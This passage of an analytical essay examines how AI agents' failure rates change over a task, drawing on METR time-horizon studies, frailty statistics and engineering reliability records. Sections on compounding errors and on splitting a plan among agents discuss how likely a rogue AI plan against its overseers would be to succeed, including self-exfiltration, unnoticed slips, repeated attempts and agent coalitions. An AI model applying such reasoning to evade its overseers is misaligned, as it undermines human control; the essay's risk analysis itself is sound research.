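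The growth of the horizons also shows how fast the hazard has fallen. Halving a constant hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, so on Ord's model the hazard was halving about every seven months. On a Weibull curve with GPT-5's shape of 0.67, cutting the hazard by 37% at every point in the task would be enough to double the horizons. Either way, the hazard has fallen from one generation of models to the next, so LeCun's formula sets no permanent limit on how long a task models can complete.

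Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make the same point from the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% the figure is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

### Errors within a single run

Success rates at different task lengths show little about what happens during a task, because each attempt counts only as a pass or a fail. Several researchers have therefore studied individual steps.

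Some steps may matter far more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of an answer into k "key" tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely settle. The two kinds have different error rates, so the chance of a correct answer is about

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Suppose each key token carries a 1% risk of error, the other tokens carry none, and the number of key tokens (k) grows only as the square root of the total number of tokens (n). A 10,000-token answer then has 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of being correct, while LeCun's formula gives it practically no chance. If k stops growing, making the answer longer doesn't make it less likely to be correct.

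However, the evidence for this slow growth is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements in which about 9% of tokens are key. If that share is the same at every length, survival still falls exponentially, but eleven times more slowly. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their model combines other people's findings and isn't fitted to data. They also expect the error rate of ordinary tokens to approach zero as context accumulates, but that isn't enough, because the rate has to fall fast enough for its sum to stay finite, as with the yearly risk of catastrophe.

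Sinha and colleagues ran a more direct test. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to make a plan or use outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

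The accuracy of individual turns also declined as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even after a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suspect that it occurs because a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

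Self-conditioning is not quite the same as a rising hazard rate. The hazard at turn 50 is the chance of a first error at that turn, given 49 correct turns before it. If a single error ruins the task, later errors that follow from it don't affect the outcome. Only the trials with a flawless history measure the hazard, which rises for the smaller models but hardly at all for the largest. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which errors can be repaired, because each mistake makes recovery harder.

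Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Their training rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also did not refer back to their earlier answers. Telling an ordinary model to check its work did not fully remove the effect.

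Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not get through four steps, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude-4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. If GPT-5's hazard was constant, its risk was about 0.01% per step. LeCun's formula, with the token as the unit, predicts that a model that writes more before answering will be wrong more often, but the opposite happened here. The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

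Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found steeper declines in nine older or smaller models. Over 10,664 runs on four kinds of synthetic task, a constant risk per step fit the results better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one kind of task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. A constant hazard would have given it about 75% at sixteen, so in this case the hazard does seem to have risen sharply.

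Mittal's more general evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from a first error, so average accuracy would fall even under a constant hazard, because a growing share of runs would already have gone wrong. Some of the projections also do not follow from the model. Mittal predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step, but 0.61 to the power 8 is about 2%.

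Mittal argues that eventual collapse is a mathematical certainty because no model was perfectly reliable on any non-trivial task. This follows if the risk per step stays above some positive minimum and no error is ever repaired. Without those conditions, collapse is no more certain than the eventual catastrophe in Yampolskiy's argument.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) likewise conclude that agents fail faster than a constant hazard implies. They tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in four length categories, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, for a total of 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. If the long tasks (30 to 120 minutes) involve four times as many steps, a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22% of them.

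That model is not typical. Eight of the ten models did better on the long tasks than the same constant-hazard formula predicts, and one of the other two did only slightly worse. Mistral 24B, for example, succeeded 63% of the time, while the formula predicts 30%. The result for Qwen3 30B also depends on treating a long task as four times as long as a short one. Measured in human time, a long task is at least six times as long, and 0.758 to the power 6 is 19%, so by that measure the model did slightly better than a constant hazard predicts.

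The choice of unit also explains some of the differences between kinds of work. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may require four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length require 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents.

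### How long a task AI can do now

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% and 80% horizons of leading models on more than a hundred software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra does not take the twelve-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the newest models can do nearly everything in the task suite. Still, twelve hours is about twelve times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data. If the hazard is constant within a task, the failure rate per minute of human work fell by roughly 92% in about a year.

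According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR still listed Opus 4.6's horizon as 12.0 hours in October 2026 and had not given horizons to several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen to about 129 days. Ord had calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, but with the faster doubling, his model gives a delay of just over two years. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours illegitimate, so some of the progress on long tasks is illusory.

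METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A model can fail at such a task without making a mistake at any particular step, so a chance of error per step may be the wrong way to describe such failures.

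The trend in these horizons is more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human completion times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

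The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. Under a constant hazard per minute, a 30-minute task would have fifteen times the cumulative hazard of a 2-minute one. The half-life model may summarise an AI model's overall results fairly, but its constant rate per minute cannot be right for all task lengths.

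### Compounding errors as a reason for comfort

LeCun was describing the limits of language models, not estimating the risk of a catastrophe. But the calculation supports his wider view that such models will not lead to superhuman intelligence, and anyone who accepts that view has less reason to fear them. Applying the calculation directly to catastrophe also requires assuming that a catastrophic plan is a long series of steps that must all succeed.

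LeCun's version of the argument treats each token as a chance to make an error. He openly assumes that errors are independent. He also implicitly assumes that the error rate e is constant, that it has a single known value, and that errors can't be corrected. The evidence is against all three implicit assumptions: error rates vary within a run, they have fallen quickly from one model to the next, and agents can repair many of their mistakes. The token is also a poor unit of exposure, since reasoning models write more and make fewer errors.

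The strongest point in the argument's favour is that an AI working against its overseers might not get the chance to repair a mistake. An agent in a software test can run a faulty command, read the error message and try again, but an AI caught copying itself to an outside server may lose access to everything. How much reassurance this offers depends on how often overseers notice mistakes. If they miss 90% of slips and the AI can repair those, a 100-step plan with a 1% chance of a slip at each step has about a 90% chance of success.

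A low chance of success per attempt also doesn't offer much protection if the AI can fail without consequence. A plan that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Attempts by the same model are usually not independent, so repeated attempts help less than that figure suggests. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of retail customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts. It succeeded on all eight of eight attempts 25% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if attempts were independent. Evidently it could do some of the tasks reliably and kept failing at others.

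Measurements of real work offer a more solid reason for comfort, one that doesn't depend on assuming a constant hazard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 21 months. Naam finds that they have been growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

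## Why a measured hazard can fall when no single hazard does

In pooled results, AI agents fail at a lower rate the further they get into a task. This could happen even if every task had its own constant hazard, as long as some tasks were harder than others. Agents would fail early on the hard tasks, so those still working after an hour would mostly be on easy ones. The measured hazard would then fall because the mix of surviving cases had changed, even if no agent had become more reliable.

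Statisticians call this kind of unobserved difference frailty. It can distort any hazard rate measured across a group or averaged over several possible worlds.

### How a mixed group loses its fragile members

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) begins with a population that is 80% frail, with a constant hazard of 0.06 a year, and 20% robust, with a constant hazard of 0.01. The pooled hazard is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the survivors.

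| Years passed | Frail share of survivors | Pooled hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 53% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 25% | 2.2% |
| 75 | 9% | 1.4% |

The pooled hazard drops by more than two thirds, although no individual's risk has changed. It continues to fall toward the robust group's 1% because almost everyone remaining belongs to that group.

The pooled hazard also falls in any other mixture of different constant rates. At time t, it is the average of h·exp(−ht) over all the members, divided by the average of exp(−ht), where h is a member's rate. The derivative of this ratio is minus the variance of the rates among the survivors, so the pooled hazard falls as long as the survivors' rates differ. In the example, the variance at the start is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05², or 0.0004, so the pooled hazard falls by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year.

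Vaupel and Yashin suggest several everyday cases. Released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes, and former smokers less likely to relapse. Each person's resolve may strengthen, or each group may include both people who have reformed and people who never will, all with constant hazards. People also get fewer new cavities as they age, possibly only because the most vulnerable parts of their teeth have already decayed.

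Pooling can also hide a rising hazard. A product's failure rate can fall early on, as defective units drop out, even if every other unit is already wearing out. Divorce rates rise and then fall with the length of a marriage. Vaupel and Yashin show that this could happen without the risk falling in any marriage, if some marriages were immune to divorce and the risk rose steadily in the rest.

### Proschan's air conditioners

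Frailty is only one possible explanation in these examples. The statistician Frank Proschan could test it in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000) because each of his machines failed many times. He had the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet airliners. The pooled times seemed to show a falling failure rate, which is odd for equipment that ought to wear out.

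*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007), a review of the field, describes how Proschan analyzed failures in 17 systems on Boeing 720s. He first tested each system for a trend over time, combined the results, and found no significant trend. He then tested the pooled data against the hypothesis that all the systems had the same constant failure rate. If they had, a pattern as strong as the one he saw would have arisen by chance only 0.7% of the time. He concluded that each system's failures fitted a constant rate, but that "to each plane may correspond a different failure rate."

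The review also refits the data with a more flexible model, which confirms that the planes differed. The standard deviation of their failure rates was about a third of the average. But the refit finds a slight upward trend in the failure rate as the systems aged (p = 0.022). The expected number of failures grew as operating time to the power 1.16, so doubling the time multiplied the failures by about 2.2. The pooled rate fell with time since the last repair even though the systems were slowly getting worse with age.

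Even that trend is an average over planes that behaved differently. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026), which uses a version of the data with 13 aircraft, notes that the failures of plane 7912 became more tightly clustered over time, while those of plane 7913 spread out. A constant rate for each plane describes the data much better than one constant rate for the fleet, but it is still an approximation.

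Proschan needed data on repeated failures to reach his conclusion. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* explains that frailty can be identified only if several individuals share it, as members of a family might, or if each individual fails several times. Otherwise, a hazard that falls within each individual can produce the same data as differences between individuals.

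### A continuous spread of rates

Cases rarely fall into two neat groups. Statisticians often assume that the rates follow a gamma distribution, which makes the calculation easy. It has two numbers, the mean rate m and a gamma shape a (not to be confused with the Weibull shape k). The smaller a is, the more the rates vary. The density at a rate h is proportional to

h^(a−1) · exp(−ah/m)

By time t, a share exp(−ht) of the cases with rate h have survived. Multiplying the density by exp(−ht) gives another gamma density with the same shape, in which a/m + t has replaced a/m. The total area under the curve shrinks to

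S(t) = (1 + mt/a)^(−a)

which is the pooled chance of survival. The average rate among the survivors, and hence the pooled hazard, is m/(1 + mt/a).

With a mean rate of 1% a year and a gamma shape of 1, survival at 100 years is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If every case had a rate of exactly 1%, it would be 37%. The gap widens quickly with time and with the spread of the rates:

| Gamma shape | Survival at 100 years | Survival at 1,000 years | Pooled hazard after 100 years |
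|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 37% | 0.005% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 40% | 0.2% |

Proschan's planes correspond to a gamma shape of about 9, so even a modest spread was enough for a statistical test to detect.

When the gamma shape is 1, the pooled hazard falls as 1/(1 + t/100), the same path used earlier for a civilisation whose yearly risk declines slowly but whose destruction is still certain. An observer watching many civilisations, each with its own fixed risk, would measure this path too. The observer therefore couldn't tell from the survival curve alone whether civilisations were learning to reduce their risk or had fixed risks that differed from one another.

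### The dispute over AI agents

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data on AI agents. He found shape parameters (k) of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone had not persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

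The shape values for most models were close to 0.6 and had changed little from one generation to the next. Progress had come instead from a lower hazard at every point in the task. Ord concluded that there was still an important gap between humans and agents. If a human with a shape of 0.37 and an agent with a shape of 0.6 have the same 50% horizon, the human has a 20% chance of success on tasks ten times that long, and the agent has a 6% chance. On tasks a tenth of the horizon, the agent has an 84% chance and the human has a 74% chance.

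Ord was less sure about the extremes. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. He slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance, but he thought the wider lesson was that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

In November, Zhao challenged the inference from the pooled curve to the agent's hazard on individual tasks. Zhao assumes that all tasks have a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, scaled by each task's difficulty, and proves that a pooled Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 can come from any k of 0.6 or more. The hazard within each task might therefore fall, stay constant or rise. Ord had made part of this point in a footnote to his 2025 paper, noting that averaging constant hazards would make the total appear to decline. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards, the pooled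 fit still gave a shape of 0.53.

The human figure of 0.37 is also a lower limit. It may reflect a greater ability to learn on the job, or bigger differences between the people or between their tasks.

METR's log-logistic curve has the same problem. It has the form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is now the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. If β is 1, this is exactly the gamma mixture with a gamma shape of 1, in which every task has a constant hazard. Any β below 1 is also compatible with constant hazards, and with falling or rising ones. The test is simple, because β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5 give a ratio of 0.18.

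The pooled curve remains a good forecast for new tasks from the same mix. An agent that has survived the first hour of such a task is more likely to survive the second, if only because the task is probably easy. But whether the agent has become any more reliable matters when someone wants to change the task or divide it up.

### What repeated runs can add

METR ran its agents several times on many of the tasks, and these repeated runs can show how much the tasks differ, just as repeated failures showed that Proschan's planes differed. The more the tasks differ in how likely the agent is to solve them, the more often runs of the same task will agree. At a task length where the agent succeeds half the time, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task is a coin flip, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half.

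Zhao uses this to estimate k. For two runs to both succeed, the agent has to survive the task's cumulative hazard twice. Under a Weibull hazard, a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long has twice the cumulative hazard. Two runs of a one-hour task are therefore as likely to both succeed as one run of a task that takes 2^(1/k) hours, which is four hours if k is 0.5, two hours if k is 1, and 1.4 hours if k is 2.

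One of Zhao's examples has three versions with the same log-logistic single-run curve, with a β of 0.8, but different values of k. At the 50% horizon, the chance that both runs succeed is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1, and 43% if k is 2.

Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that in METR's data all the runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites work by Merlet Echavarría on the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Under a constant hazard, this length should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so by this measure the hazard rises within tasks.

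Two runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as when they start at the same time and the same server fault stops both. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from separate batches.

The analysis covered two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The confidence interval for k did not lie entirely below 1 in any of the hundreds of valid versions of the main analysis. The analysis therefore did not find a falling hazard within tasks, though Zhao does not claim this proves there isn't one.

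Zhao's other result concerns frontier models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the older release, all five had intervals entirely above 1, even with runs from separate batches. In the newer one, nine out of ten had such intervals when Zhao used all pairs of runs, and three out of five did with separate batches. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. Errors in the human times and changes in the mix of tasks might explain the difference, but Zhao could not establish the cause.

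For two of the frontier models, the evidence of a rising hazard doesn't depend entirely on repeated runs. Zhao's fit to the older release gives GPT-5 a β of 1.11, and β could not exceed 1 if every task had a constant or falling hazard. But METR's published horizons imply a β below 1 for the same model, so the conclusion that GPT-5 has a rising hazard on some tasks is not secure, because it changes with the fitting method.

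### Is the start of a long task as hard as a short task?

Even perfect data on repeated runs would not be enough to show that k measures a change within a task. That reading also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data normally cannot test this, because each task has only one length and each run counts only as a pass or a fail. If long tasks are harder from the beginning, success falls more steeply with length, and the estimate of k comes out too high.

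Such data can refute the assumption in special cases, for example if an agent does better on longer versions of the same tasks. But as long as the success rate for each task falls with length, a single survival curve will always fit the results, whatever happened during the early steps. In that case, no statistical method can test the assumption without more data.

Zhao collected such data in four experiments. In each, a language model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. It had to multiply the number by the first coefficient on one list, add the first on the other, and repeat this with the result and the next pair of coefficients. All the values stayed between 0 and 9, and a program could check every step. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so under the prefix assumption, the success rate on those steps should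 be the same in both versions.

The models got the same opening steps right less often when the chain was longer. Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each chain eight times at each length. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. In the next two experiments, with the same model, the gap was between 9.5 and 14 points. In the fourth, gpt-oss-20b's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

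Part of the reason is that the longer version requires the model to find the right coefficients in longer lists. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked only for the first 24 values, most of the gap remained, although the prompt was only 144 tokens longer. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the gap, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect. Some of its runs gave no readable answer, but the effect persisted when Zhao excluded them.

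These experiments also allow a test that compares two points in the same runs, so it does not need the prefix assumption. Under a constant hazard, the chance of completing 48 steps is the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the measured chance of completing 48 steps was on average 49.5 percentage points lower than that square, so the hazard was higher in the second half of at least some chains than in the first. With gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, the shortfall was 13.2 points.

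Zhao then analysed the Qwen3-8B results as if only the final outcomes were available. The method came from an anonymous 2026 submission, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, which had found a k above 1 in METR's data. In one experiment, the estimate of k was 7.45 from the final outcomes and 4.20 from the steps within the runs. Zhao disregards the exact size of the difference because the method tends to overshoot. But the estimate from final outcomes was higher in all five comparisons, as would be expected if longer tasks are harder from the start.

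The experiments used two fairly small models and one kind of artificial task, so they cannot show how METR's agents behave, but they do show that the prefix assumption can fail badly. The falling curve that persuaded Ord is therefore poor evidence that agents grow more reliable during a task, and Zhao's estimates from METR's data are only weak evidence that they grow less reliable.

### Splitting a plan among several agents

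A forum argument about rogue AI rests on the assumption that each agent's hazard really does fall as it works. Suppose that AI agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a Weibull shape of 0.7, and want to carry out a plan that would take a person 160 hours. One agent working alone has a 16% chance of success. If ten agents split the plan into 16-hour parts, each has a 69% chance of completing its part, and the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%. The conclusion is that agents cannot overcome their limits by forming coalitions, because each new agent starts again at the high early hazard.

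This reassuring conclusion is wrong because the measured hazard can fall across tasks of different difficulty even when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose that each plan has a constant hazard h and that plans differ only in difficulty. One agent completes the plan with probability exp(−160h). If ten agents split the plan equally, each completes its part with probability exp(−16h). Multiplying these ten probabilities gives exp(−160h) again, so splitting the plan doesn't change its chance of success.

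The figure of 2.6% comes from multiplying ten pooled averages, as if each part were a separate random draw from METR's tasks. If the parts of the plan vary in difficulty independently of one another, a single agent faces the same ten parts and also has a 2.6% chance. If the parts all share the plan's level of difficulty, the coalition has the same 16% chance as the single agent. The sixfold gap comes from assuming the first kind of plan for the coalition and the second for the single agent.

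If the hazard rises within each task, splitting a plan among fresh agents helps. With a k of 2, a tenth of the plan has a hundredth of its cumulative hazard, so ten agents together face a tenth of the total. If one agent had a 50% chance of completing the plan, ten would have a 93% chance. Zhao saw something similar on a small scale when Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task. Its failure rate in each block of six steps fell back to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step chain. But Zhao had to supply the correct value at step 24. A coalition of agents would need its own way to check each part before passing it on, and the handovers might introduce new errors.

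The forum argument would work if agents learned a job while doing it and lost that knowledge when they handed the job over. That is plausible for some kinds of work, but METR's curve is no evidence for it.

The same mistake overstates how much repeated attempts help. Using the forum argument's figures, a single agent that tries the whole plan ten times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. But attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If 16% of such plans always work and the rest never do, the chance of success after ten attempts is still 16%.

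### When the unknown is which world we live in

An estimate of AI risk can also be a mixture, of possible worlds rather than tasks. Suppose that the hazard of an AI catastrophe is constant and equally likely to be 2% a year or zero. The risk over a century is then 86% in the dangerous world and zero in the safe one, which averages to 43%. A known hazard of 1% a year, the average of the two rates, would give a risk of 63%.

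Averaging the hazards before compounding overstates the risk, as it does with Hellman's range of rates for nuclear war. Here it also changes the long-run risk. A known hazard of 1% makes catastrophe eventually certain, but under the mixture the risk never exceeds 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the catastrophe cannot happen.

| Years survived | Total risk up to then, as seen from the start | Chance that this is the 2% world, given survival | Average hazard per year from then on |
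|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 35 | 25% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 43% | 12% | 0.24% |
| 200 | 49% | 2% | 0.04% |

The average hazard stays above zero in every year, since no amount of survival can rule out the dangerous world. But its sum over all time is finite (ln 2, or about 0.69), so there is a chance of surviving forever. The argument that any lasting risk makes catastrophe certain therefore fails when the lasting risk is an average that includes some chance of zero risk.

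The risk has a strict limit of 50% only if the hazard in the safe world is exactly zero. If that hazard is 0.01% a year, the risk is 44% over a century and 55% over a thousand years, and then slowly approaches 100%. This difference hardly matters over the periods that most people plan for.

In this example, surviving for a century doesn't make either world safer. The hazard in the dangerous world is still 2% in year 101. The average falls from 1% to 0.24% only because survivors are probably in the safe world, just as an agent still working after an hour is probably on an easy task. A government that took the falling average as proof that its policies had worked would be wrong, because no policy caused the fall.

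The reverse mistake is also possible. Vaupel and Yashin describe a population in which death rates before the age of 24 are cut in half. Death rates in later life then appear to rise because more frail people survive to those ages, although nobody's risk at any age has increased. Now suppose that a safeguard makes an AI catastrophe impossible in both worlds for a century and then stops working. Surviving that century is no evidence of which world we are in, so the average hazard afterwards is 1% a year. Without the safeguard, survivors would have faced an average of 0.24%. The average is higher with the safeguard because it kept the people of the dangerous world alive, and their hazard after the century is 2% a year, the same as it would have been without the safeguard.

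Vaupel and Yashin apply a similar model to an imperfect vaccine, which may protect some people completely and others not at all. Researchers can estimate the share it protects by following many vaccinated people. The 50% in the example can't be estimated this way, because humanity has only one history to observe and a catastrophe of this kind could happen only once. It has to rest on judgments about how AI works.

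Treating an average hazard as the real one can greatly distort estimates of the value of preventing extinction. In Thorstad's model, removing this century's risk is worth one century if the risk is constant, and far more if the risk will later fall. Suppose that the risk per century is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The average risk falls over time as survivors become more confident that they are in the safer world, which looks like the end of a time of perils. Using that falling average, removing this century's risk appears to be worth about 556 centuries, although it is worth only one century in either world.

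The correct answer is one century. Removing this century's risk raises the expected length of the future from four centuries to five in the 20% world, and from 9,999 to 10,000 in the 0.01% world. The figure of 556 comes from treating the people saved as typical survivors, most of whom have a long future ahead of them. But nearly all of the people saved live in the 20% world, where they would face the same risk again the next century.

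## What engineering records show about failure rates over time

Records of AI failures cover only a few years. Engineers have much longer records for electronics and aircraft, many from machines that mechanics repaired after each failure and returned to service. Engineers also began by assuming a constant hazard, and many kept that assumption long after the records stopped supporting it.

### Why engineers assumed a constant rate

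In the Second World War, electronic tubes were the parts of electronic systems most likely to fail, and engineers wanted to estimate a system's reliability before building it. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) traces the history of the US military handbook that became the standard way to do this. An engineer looks up a failure rate for each type of part and multiplies it by factors such as temperature and quality. Because the rates don't change with age, the engineer can then add them up without knowing how old each part is. The 1965 edition gave a single rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for all integrated circuits made on one chip. A device that needs 1,000 such chips to work would fail 400 times per million hours, or once every 2,500 hours on average.

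Military contracts often required use of the handbook, and other sources of failure rates fell out of use. Experiments around 1960 suggested that the failure rates of electronic systems fell with time, but supporters of the constant rate dismissed the results as anomalies. In the 1980s some of them alleged, without supporting analysis, that the data had been manipulated to discredit the constant rate.

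A respectable theoretical argument also supports the constant rate. Suppose a building has 1,000 new lamps that each last roughly 1,000 hours, and a caretaker replaces each one as soon as it burns out. Hardly any lamps fail in the first few hundred hours, then most fail close together. After many rounds of replacement, the lamps' ages are thoroughly mixed, and the building has a constant failure rate of about one lamp per hour, even though each lamp becomes more likely to fail as it ages.

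Drenick proved a general version of this in 1960. Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick’s failure law of complex equipment*, set out the conditions. The system must have many parts that fail independently, each causing at most a tiny share of the failures. Repairs must take almost no time, and the system must have run long enough to reach a steady state. In one of their simulations, ten parts were enough to give a nearly constant failure rate. They apply the theorem to the pipes in a nuclear power plant, which may run more than 40 miles in thousands of sections.

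*Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* points out that even ordinary equipment often wears out before it reaches the steady state. The theorem gives even less support for a constant yearly risk of AI catastrophe, because developers replace models within months, a few causes may account for most of the danger, and nobody repairs the system after a catastrophe. The theorem is better suited to minor faults, such as those of an online service that runs on thousands of separate machines.

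### The bathtub curve and the airline records

Supporters of the constant rate used the bathtub curve to reconcile it with the falling rates in the data. On this curve, the hazard falls at first as defective units fail (a phase engineers call infant mortality), stays constant for a long middle period, and rises at the end as parts wear out. However, the middle period can start very late. According to Peter and colleagues, the organisations behind two industry standards had to extend the early phase to 10,000 and 100,000 hours (the latter more than eleven years of continuous use) to fit their data.

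In 1978 two United Airlines engineers, Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, published a study of how the hazard of the airline's equipment changed with age. They found six patterns, and only 4% of items followed the bathtub curve. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) compares their figures, which it dates to 1968, with those of two later studies:

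| How the hazard changes with age | United Airlines, 1968 | Swedish study, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High at first, then constant or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |
| Constant throughout | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| Low at first, then quickly up to a constant level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Gradually rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Constant or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | 1% | 17% |
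| Bathtub | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Airlines had long overhauled equipment at fixed ages. But 89% of the items in Nowlan and Heap's study had no wear-out phase, so an age limit could not make them more reliable. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains that an overhaul could even do harm, because taking apart and reassembling a working machine exposes it again to the higher risk of early failure ("infant mortality").

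In the three studies, between 77% and 92% of items showed no age-related rise in hazard late in life. NASA describes this range as the share of failures that are random, which makes a constant hazard look like the normal case, but in the two aircraft studies most of those items had a high early hazard. Only 14% of the airline's items had a constant hazard from the start, though 89% eventually settled at a constant or nearly constant level. Peter and colleagues call every method based on a constant rate "fundamentally flawed", which is right for new equipment but seems too harsh for complex equipment that has been in service for some time.

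The percentages are limited because they count types of equipment rather than failures, and they come from aircraft and ships. Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, adds that an infant-mortality curve looks the same as a bathtub curve until the equipment has run long enough to show whether it wears out. The early fall in the failure rate may also be partly a frailty effect.

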